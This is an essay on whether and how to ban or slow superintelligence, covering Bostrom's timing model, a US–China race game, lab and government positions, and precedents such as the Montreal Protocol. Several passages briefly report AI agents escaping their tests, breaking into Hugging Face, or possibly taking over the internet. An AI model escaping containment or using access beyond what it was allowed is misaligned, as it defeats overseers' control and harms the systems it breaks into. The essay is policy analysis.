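Long waits make sense in this model only when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate pace. This is because very fast research soon makes the danger small enough to accept, while very slow research adds little safety as people die during the wait. Almost everyone alive today would die during the eighty years of delay that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so by Bostrom's measure their proposal is nearly the same as never building superintelligence.

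The model makes short delays look too expensive, though. To give people an average of 40 years left, Bostrom has them die at a constant 2.5% a year, over three times the actual rate. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are probably decades away. His formula for the best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this gives the eight months in the table. With the actual death rate of 0.7%, it gives about twelve years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

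Bostrom also thinks a delay would do the most good once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because he expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can test such a system directly. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which is almost the opposite of a ban on building. His approach also requires researchers to keep the finished system confined while they study it, and some of 2026's AI agents escaped from their tests.

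### Whose wishes count?

Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this choice is reckless when politicians might read the paper as advice. He also argues that the model leaves out what living people want. Many would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a small chance of everyone dying, and a planner who launched superintelligence for their own good would be overruling them. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch.

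In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he does not endorse the paper's moral standpoint as the whole truth and was working out one part of a more complicated view. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but governments that spend little on the distant future may still care whether there is one. Other participants objected that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI.

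Consent is a problem for a ban too. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, because they are less likely to live until a safer one. A majority could vote for a delay that most of its members would survive but many in the minority would not.

### Could narrow AI provide the cures?

Supporters of a ban can reply that medicine doesn't need superintelligence. Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, and has no general ability to make plans and carry them out. If narrow AI could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, a ban would leave only the other half unprevented, and the break-even point would fall from 0.7 points to 0.4.

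Much of what Amodei wants from AI in drug development looks achievable with narrow tools. They could predict whether a compound is toxic, help choose doses, and search large datasets for early signs that a treatment works. The approval process would also delay drugs developed by a superintelligence, and regulators could speed it up without waiting for one to be built.

Narrow AI is a less convincing substitute in research on ageing, which contributes to a large share of deaths. Someone has to decide which biological processes to target, design the experiments and make sense of unexpected results, and that work doesn't divide neatly into tasks for specialised programs. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, spending fifty years on AI safety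 would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. But he notes that progress in longevity medicine has been slow. One participant in the online discussion complained that Bostrom had modelled eight scenarios for safety research without estimating how likely a breakthrough in treating ageing was.

Human scientists could also keep using today's general models under a ban as limited as the one in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. But the limits on algorithm research that Scher and colleagues propose could slow the development of even narrow tools. How much medicine would lose under a ban therefore depends a good deal on what the ban covers.

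### Surveillance and the power to enforce

Some opponents of a ban worry more about who would enforce it than about the cures that would be lost. Kurzweil argued that because the dangerous technologies are also the beneficial ones, "you cannot relinquish them without a broad totalitarian system". According to More, relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. Bostrom lists the same danger among the ways a pause could go wrong. He warns that a strictly enforced worldwide ban might drift towards global totalitarianism, while a weakly enforced one would leave the work to secret programmes and the least cooperative countries.

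Kurzweil and More were thinking mainly of technologies that a small laboratory could develop, and policing those would mean watching many people. Frontier AI currently needs enormous data centres, so inspectors could watch far fewer buildings and chip owners. But Bostrom worries that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause until a dangerous model could run on an ordinary computer, and enforcers would then have to search homes and offices. Restrictions on research are already closer to what Kurzweil feared, because they require someone to check what scientists are working on.

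This danger also exists without a ban. Kurzweil himself wanted police to use computer-assisted surveillance against people who misused new technologies. Amodei warns that powerful AI could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy" by working out the private details of every citizen's life or running armies of drones that never refuse an order. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement carries some authoritarian risk but think the present course carries more.

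The effects of a ban depend largely on whether it also binds the governments that enforce it. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public could see less of it and a government could use it to seize power. A ban without that exemption would avoid this only if the most powerful states let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret facilities.

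## Is stopping AI an unattainable goal?

Many people who accept that powerful AI is dangerous still oppose a ban because they think it can't work. Some argue that somebody will eventually invent anything that can be invented. Others argue that rival countries will race to build it, or that a ban would stop only the people who obey it. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, so each needs its own evidence.

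### Will everything that can be invented be invented?

Bostrom made the broadest claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), calling it the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

That exception makes the conjecture a poor argument against a ban, because a ban is meant to make certain efforts cease and the conjecture gives no reason to think they can't. The conjecture would also hold whether a capability arrived in 2030 or 2130, but the extra century could determine whether anyone learns to control superintelligence first. Bostrom himself has long argued that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

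The conjecture is a bigger problem for supporters of a permanent ban. Its exception concerns science and technology as a whole, but a ban on superintelligence would still let people make better chips and study the brain. Superintelligence would therefore become easier and cheaper to build every decade, and a permanent ban would have to keep preventing it indefinitely, while a conditional ban would have to last only until its conditions were met.

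*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment, or giving up the technology, viable. They thought it had the same problems as regulating AI research, but to a greater degree. They knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had given up for good, and they saw no theoretical reason why relinquishment should work in future.

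That is a reasonable verdict on giving up AI forever, but most current proposals don't go that far. Training a leading model has also become much more expensive since Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote, and a technology that only a few companies can afford is easier to restrict than one that any university department could develop.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, challenged this pessimism in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that many people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down without giving the idea much thought. She argued that slowing down could begin without a world treaty. Researchers who believe their work might kill everyone could agree among themselves not to do it, and funders could spend their money elsewhere. She pointed out that societies have held back other valuable technologies over much smaller dangers.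 She also doubted that the incentive to build AI is as strong as people assume, because owners gain nothing from a machine that kills them.

### Would only lawbreakers be left?

Kurzweil argued against Joy that giving up whole fields of technology would push the work into secrecy and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. This is a serious objection to banning something that a few people can make in a rented laboratory. It is much weaker against a ban on frontier training, because a criminal gang can't easily hide a data centre or pay for one. The objection would become strong again if training became cheap, or if criminals could start from a powerful model that somebody had already published.

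For now, only governments, or companies that a government protects, could break a ban by building a frontier model in secret. A country that expects a rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first, so the worry about lawbreakers is mostly that countries will race each other to build these models.

### The race as a game between two states

Suppose two states, such as the United States and China, must each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. A state that builds it alone gains a lead worth 10, and the other loses 5 by falling behind. If both build or both hold back, neither gains on the other and each scores 0. But once anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe that costs both states 100, whoever caused it. The numbers are only illustrative. Each state can then expect these scores on average:

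| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* |
| Build | 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* | −100*p* |

If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 100*p*, or when *p* is below 1/11 (about 9%). If the rival builds, both states face the same chance of catastrophe whether or not the other state builds too, but holding back risks falling behind, so building is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1.

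When the risk is below 1/11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whether or not the other builds, but if both build, they end up worse off than if both had held back. At a 5% risk, a state that builds alone can expect a score of 4.5, so each is tempted to break a promise to hold back. If both build, each can expect −5.

Above 1/11, neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual building is stable too, because neither wants to be the only one to stop. Each state's decision then depends on how much it trusts the other. Holding back is the better bet when a state's confidence that its rival will also hold back is above (1 − *p*)/(21*p* − 1), which gives these figures:

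| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough; building always pays |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 5% |

A state that took the danger seriously would therefore need surprisingly little trust. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, discussed a 20% risk with Zhang (张, 2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), attributing the figure to pioneers of the field such as Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. He thinks that as long as either the United States or China refuses to accept limits, other countries will have little reason to slow down on their own. The game gives the same result at a 20% risk, because building is still the best reply to a rival that builds.

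The 9% threshold depends on the chosen scores. The threshold is the value of the lead divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. If that harm is scored at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain, so in their view a leader who understands the danger has nothing to gain from the lead.

### What the game leaves out

Real governments estimate *p* differently. If American leaders put it at 2% and Chinese leaders at 20%, the Americans will build powerful AI whether or not China does, and China's best response is to build it too. One sceptical government is enough to start the race, so an agreement requires both to be worried.

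In the game, a second project also adds no danger, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that each project has a separate chance *p* of causing the catastrophe. A state that joins the race then adds to its own danger, and once *p* is above 5%, it does better by holding back even if its rival builds. Above 1/11 (about 9%), holding back is best whatever the rival does. This is close to Grace's point about incentives. The truth probably lies between the two versions, because rival laboratories use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. However, a race could also make both careless, which would raise the risk further.

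The game's third omission is the value of cures and economic growth, which both sides might enjoy whoever built the AI. Including it would favour building. If successful AI were worth a further 10 to each state, both would prefer a world where both build to one where both hold back at any *p* below 1/11, or about 9%. The prisoner's dilemma would then apply only between about 9% and 17%, and the problem of trust would begin above 17%.

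Real states also make many decisions over several years. If each can see what the other is doing, it can hold back and resume if the other cheats, which makes restraint safer to try. This safeguard depends on inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing a secret project before it succeeds. Finally, most of the competitors are companies, and one government can restrain all the companies under its authority by law. That makes competition between OpenAI and Anthropic a much easier problem than competition between the United States and China.

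### What AI companies and their staff want

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same reasoning to the companies, which might all be safer if they slowed down together but would each risk defeat by slowing down alone. Many of their employees agree. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff from several rival companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories expect AI to automate AI research, perhaps soon, and fear that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

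The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways, both technical and political, of controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

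Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. But the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz noticed hardly any signatories from Elon Musk's AI company.

The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now, let alone a ban. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This restraint brought in people who disagree about almost everything else. Dean Ball, who argued against the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and now works at OpenAI, signed because he thinks having no plan for a slowdown would be negligent, although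 he doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. Some signatories went further in comments that Mowshowitz collected. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Soares found the statement too mild. As he describes the debate, some experts give AI a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately. The game is hard to apply even within the lower range, because 2% and 20% are on opposite sides of the threshold.

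The companies' claim that none of them can slow down alone is only partly true. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and Anthropic later delayed a model by six weeks. Both are still among the leaders. But a pause of several weeks is very different from one of several years, especially when, by Axios' estimate, about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Anthropic also argued, in a remark quoted in Downes's commentary on Amodei's essay, that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing.

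### Amodei's pacing and the plan for 2040

In September, Amodei went further than the statement and called for companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate AI research, and because the Hugging Face breach convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

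In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that careful companies can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Infeasibility is the weakest of Amodei's reasons against stopping AI, because his own plan eventually needs China's cooperation too. Checking that a company is improving its models slowly enough is probably harder than checking that it has stopped. Amodei also wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and he would keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind, unless it fears a catastrophe more than it minds trailing the United States.

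Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning the race. He also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since laws change what is profitable to build.

The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious proposal, which Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. Its researchers, who include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. They want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would then improve their models gradually and disclose everything except the weights so that outsiders could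 check their work.

This plan deals with China's objection better than Amodei's does, because it would spread power among more countries and companies. It would also remove much of the secrecy that makes each side suspect the other. But both governments would have to give up hope of winning, and Kokotajlo recognises that his audience may not listen.

### The American government's position

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he said some guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about "things that won't happen". *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) also quotes his reason for wanting to stay ahead of China: "whoever wins AI wins." In terms of the game, he believes that *p* is close to zero and the prize is very large. Given those beliefs, building AI makes sense regardless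 of what China does.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control. If an escaped agent from one country attacked systems in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but the channel does not limit what either country builds.

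The day after the visit ended, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared the fear of AI to what he considers hoaxes, such as global warming, and explained why he didn't want to cooperate with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

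By November, Trump sounded less certain. He met Xi again at a summit in Shenzhen, and on 20 November he said they had agreed "to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that both sides wanted to keep humans involved in military decisions. Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Thibodeau (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. "Guardrails" could mean almost anything, and neither leader had announced a limit on the speed or power of AI. But two months earlier Trump had not wanted to cooperate at all, so his position can evidently change.

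### The Chinese government's position

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country could manage such dangers alone.

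According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy. It at least shows that a Chinese official can now discuss extinction from AI in front of the Party's leadership, which undermines the common assumption that only Westerners worry about it.

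But Qing Yuan's essay blames governments for moving too slowly and asks them to catch up, partly by using AI to detect and respond to risks. It doesn't call for slowing the technology, which is how Amodei wants to close the same gap. Qing Yuan also objects to "unilateral export controls" and defends the right of developing countries to share in AI, citing World Bank figures that 87% of large models are in a few rich countries. A Chinese negotiator who took this position would probably ask for access to chips in return for any limit on training, but Amodei doesn't want to concede that access.

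Chinese companies are also going ahead without an agreement. Thibodeau reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but don't yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, they may see the race much as Trump did in September, as a contest for a valuable prize with little chance of catastrophe.

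People who want more international cooperation on AI also disagree about where it should begin. Qing Yuan recommends starting with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and expects trust to grow from there. Miailhe would start with the risks of AI escaping control and of criminals misusing it, and would first work on ways to detect and respond to incidents. The channel agreed in September fits his approach. Qing Yuan's approach would leave talks about limiting frontier training until near the end, possibly long after the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could seize the internet.

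## Have dangerous technologies been given up before?

Sotala and Yampolskiy were right that humanity has never permanently given up a general, multi-use technology. But governments and scientists have given up or limited a fair number of narrower ones, including some worth a lot of money. How well the limits held depended largely on how useful the technology was and how easily outsiders could notice a breach.

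| Technology | What people agreed not to do | Usefulness | How outsiders can detect a breach | Who broke the rule, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Develop, make or stockpile them | Low for states that have nuclear weapons | With difficulty; the treaty provides no inspectors | The Soviet Union, for nearly 20 years, with no real penalty |
| Nuclear weapons (1968) | Acquire them, apart from five existing nuclear powers | Very high | Inspections, satellites, earthquake sensors | North Korea built them and faces sanctions; Iraq and Libya tried and failed |
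| Recombinant DNA (1975) | Carry out certain gene-splicing experiments | High | Funders, colleagues, published papers | A few laboratories, with minor consequences |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Create babies this way | Low so far | Births, leaks, trial records | He Jiankui, who went to prison |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals (1987) | Make and sell them | High, but substitutes existed | Air samples from around the world | Factories in eastern China; emissions fell after scientists noticed |
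| Mirror-image bacteria (since 2024) | Create them | Unknown | With difficulty | Nobody, as far as anyone knows |

### Biological and nuclear weapons

The United States ended its offensive germ-weapons programme in 1969, partly because such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Three years later, it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention relies mostly on trust. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that required verification, and the convention is not one of them. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

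The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Outsiders learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. The convention may have discouraged other states, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

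Limits on nuclear weapons have worked better than most people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in technology law, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Several countries gave up their programmes because the United States promised to defend them or threatened to withdraw its support, so fear of the technology was only part of the reason.

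The states that already had large arsenals kept them. The United States once had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 40,000. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States and Russia have since cut these to roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, but no other nuclear power has negotiated a limit. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

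In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the defence analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note that most states have given up poison gas, while South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They conclude that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states will give it up. This is discouraging for a ban on AI, because governments expect AI to be extremely useful in war. But Scharre and Lamberth also find that agreements are easier when only a few countries have to join, and very few can currently train a frontier model.

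### Recombinant DNA and gene-edited babies

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules. According to Scher and colleagues, the rules prohibited cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes. Most other work could resume in suitably secure laboratories.

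Everyone may have observed the original moratorium, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) states, but not everyone obeyed the rules that followed. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again. Experience soon suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, and the US National Institutes of Health relaxed most of its rules within about five years. Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982.

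Asilomar therefore delayed a technology and made it safer, but nobody gave it up. Critics have since complained that scientists settled the matter with little public involvement. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinances on the research. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that these did not deter the biotechnology company Biogen, which chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because the rules were consistent and enforceable. However, those rules regulated how Biogen did its work and did not ban it.

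Human cloning has stayed off limits. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, and these bans are fairly easy to keep because cloning is risky and people who want children nearly always have other options.

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has been harder to prevent. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade the procedure, and scientists around the world condemned him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

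The punishment seems to have deterred imitators, since no one else has announced such a birth. But interest remains, and in 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing. One scientist with a small team had already broken the rule, and colleagues who knew of his plans did not stop him.

### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the clearest success. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Under the protocol, countries have cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99%. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a similar international effort for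 AI, notes that the protocol was the first UN treaty that every country ratified.

Manufacturers could sell hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) instead of CFCs, so consumers hardly noticed the change. Signatories also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. Cheating could be detected because CFCs, unlike AI training, leave a trace in the atmosphere that anyone with the right instruments can measure. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities investigated.

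### Mirror bacteria

The newest case, mirror bacteria, is the most like a ban on superintelligence, because scientists want to stop something that does not exist yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) explains that antibodies might not work against it, antibiotics might fail, and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

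In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (quoted by GMWatch). This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build, as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* does. Some of the signatories had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The geneticist George Church also signed, although he had told a reporter in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

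An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) was not convinced of the danger, and thought the scientists had paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the many drugs that might help.

In July 2026, the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which is based on the principle that some experiments should not go ahead "in any circumstance". An article in the Chinese journal Keji Daobao (科技导报, 2026), *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial"), reports that the policy denies federal money to mirror-life research, but that no government has yet passed a law banning such research.

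It is too early to call this a success. Ireland reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism, but also that making one would take another 10 to 30 years. Scientists are giving up something they can't make yet and that nobody is selling. Restraint will be harder as they get closer, because mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and some of the research on them also brings scientists closer to making a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would stop short of making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

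*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. It advises the United States to work with China from the start and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects that another country is pursuing it. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make much the same argument. Biologists have so far taken the argument much more seriously than AI companies have, probably partly because biologists have less to lose.

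### What researchers found when they looked for more cases

Maas has compiled about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though Maas cautions that many need further study. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that spread radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The list also includes a ten-year AI programme to build "machines that think", which the American military research agency DARPA cancelled in the early 1990s, spending the money on more practical computing instead.

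Maas argues that people underestimate how often dangerous technologies are given up. An abandoned project may leave only a few documents in an archive, so it is easier to forget than a weapon that was built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Some of the projects he studied were dropped for that reason, or because they cost too much or officials quarrelled. He finds only a few cases in which people held back because of the risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure.

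That makes 160 a poor measure of how often people resist temptation. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries were also much worse than petrol. Other cases were only delays. India postponed its nuclear weapons but later built them, and a rival approach may have held back neural networks for decades before they came to dominate AI. Nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been, so the list also can't yield a success rate.

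Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, has used a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harms that would fall mainly on others. By late 2023, it had investigated three, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons among those still to examine. Rick Korzekwa summarised the results in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023):

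- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the experiments that would have to come first.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries have forgone billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives that cleaner air would have saved.
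- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.** These might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics boards rarely allow them, and the first one for a COVID-19 vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These sums are much larger than one would expect people to give up. Korzekwa credits social norms for this restraint, particularly when regulations back them up. Regulators also tend to refuse approval because they get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. Restraint can then reinforce itself. Because companies built fewer reactors, they learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power stayed uncompetitive.

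But the norms did not always last. Scientists avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. The norms were not always wise, either. Korzekwa thinks the public is badly mistaken to support the present nuclear safety rules. His biggest doubt about the findings is who could have collected the trillions. For example, a cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, but no company could charge them for it.

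### How AI differs

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence, uses history only to show that the idea of such a treaty isn't absurd. Scher doesn't present it as proof that the treaty would work, and lists several ways in which AI is a harder case.

He first notes that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies develop most AI. This difference matters less than it might seem, because private companies also made CFCs, which were still phased out. But companies can lobby against a ban.

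AI is also harder to divide into safe and dangerous uses. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered countries help with nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb, but a more capable AI model tends to be both more useful and more dangerous. Scharre and Lamberth, writing about military AI, think a rule of "no AI" would be as unworkable as "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. States did ban particular products of industrialisation, such as exploding bullets. A ban on superintelligence is closer to banning a particular product, but it needs a careful definition. In 1899, governments banned shells filled with poison gas but not canisters, which Germany used to release gas in the First World War.

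People do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, either, whereas nearly everyone fears nuclear and biological weapons. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone tried to control them. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did nothing comparable. Even a disaster might not produce a sensible response. Korzekwa thinks Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but many people took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

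The last item on Scher's list is money. He put the market for CFCs around the time of the Montreal Protocol at roughly $10 billion, and compared it with the $4 trillion value of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips. That exaggerates the gap, because the CFC figure measures sales, while Nvidia's share price reflects many years of expected profits. Nvidia's sales in its last full financial year before he spoke were about $130 billion, which is 13 times the CFC figure, or about five times after adjusting for inflation. Scher guessed that the AI industry as a whole was around 30 times as large as the CFC market.

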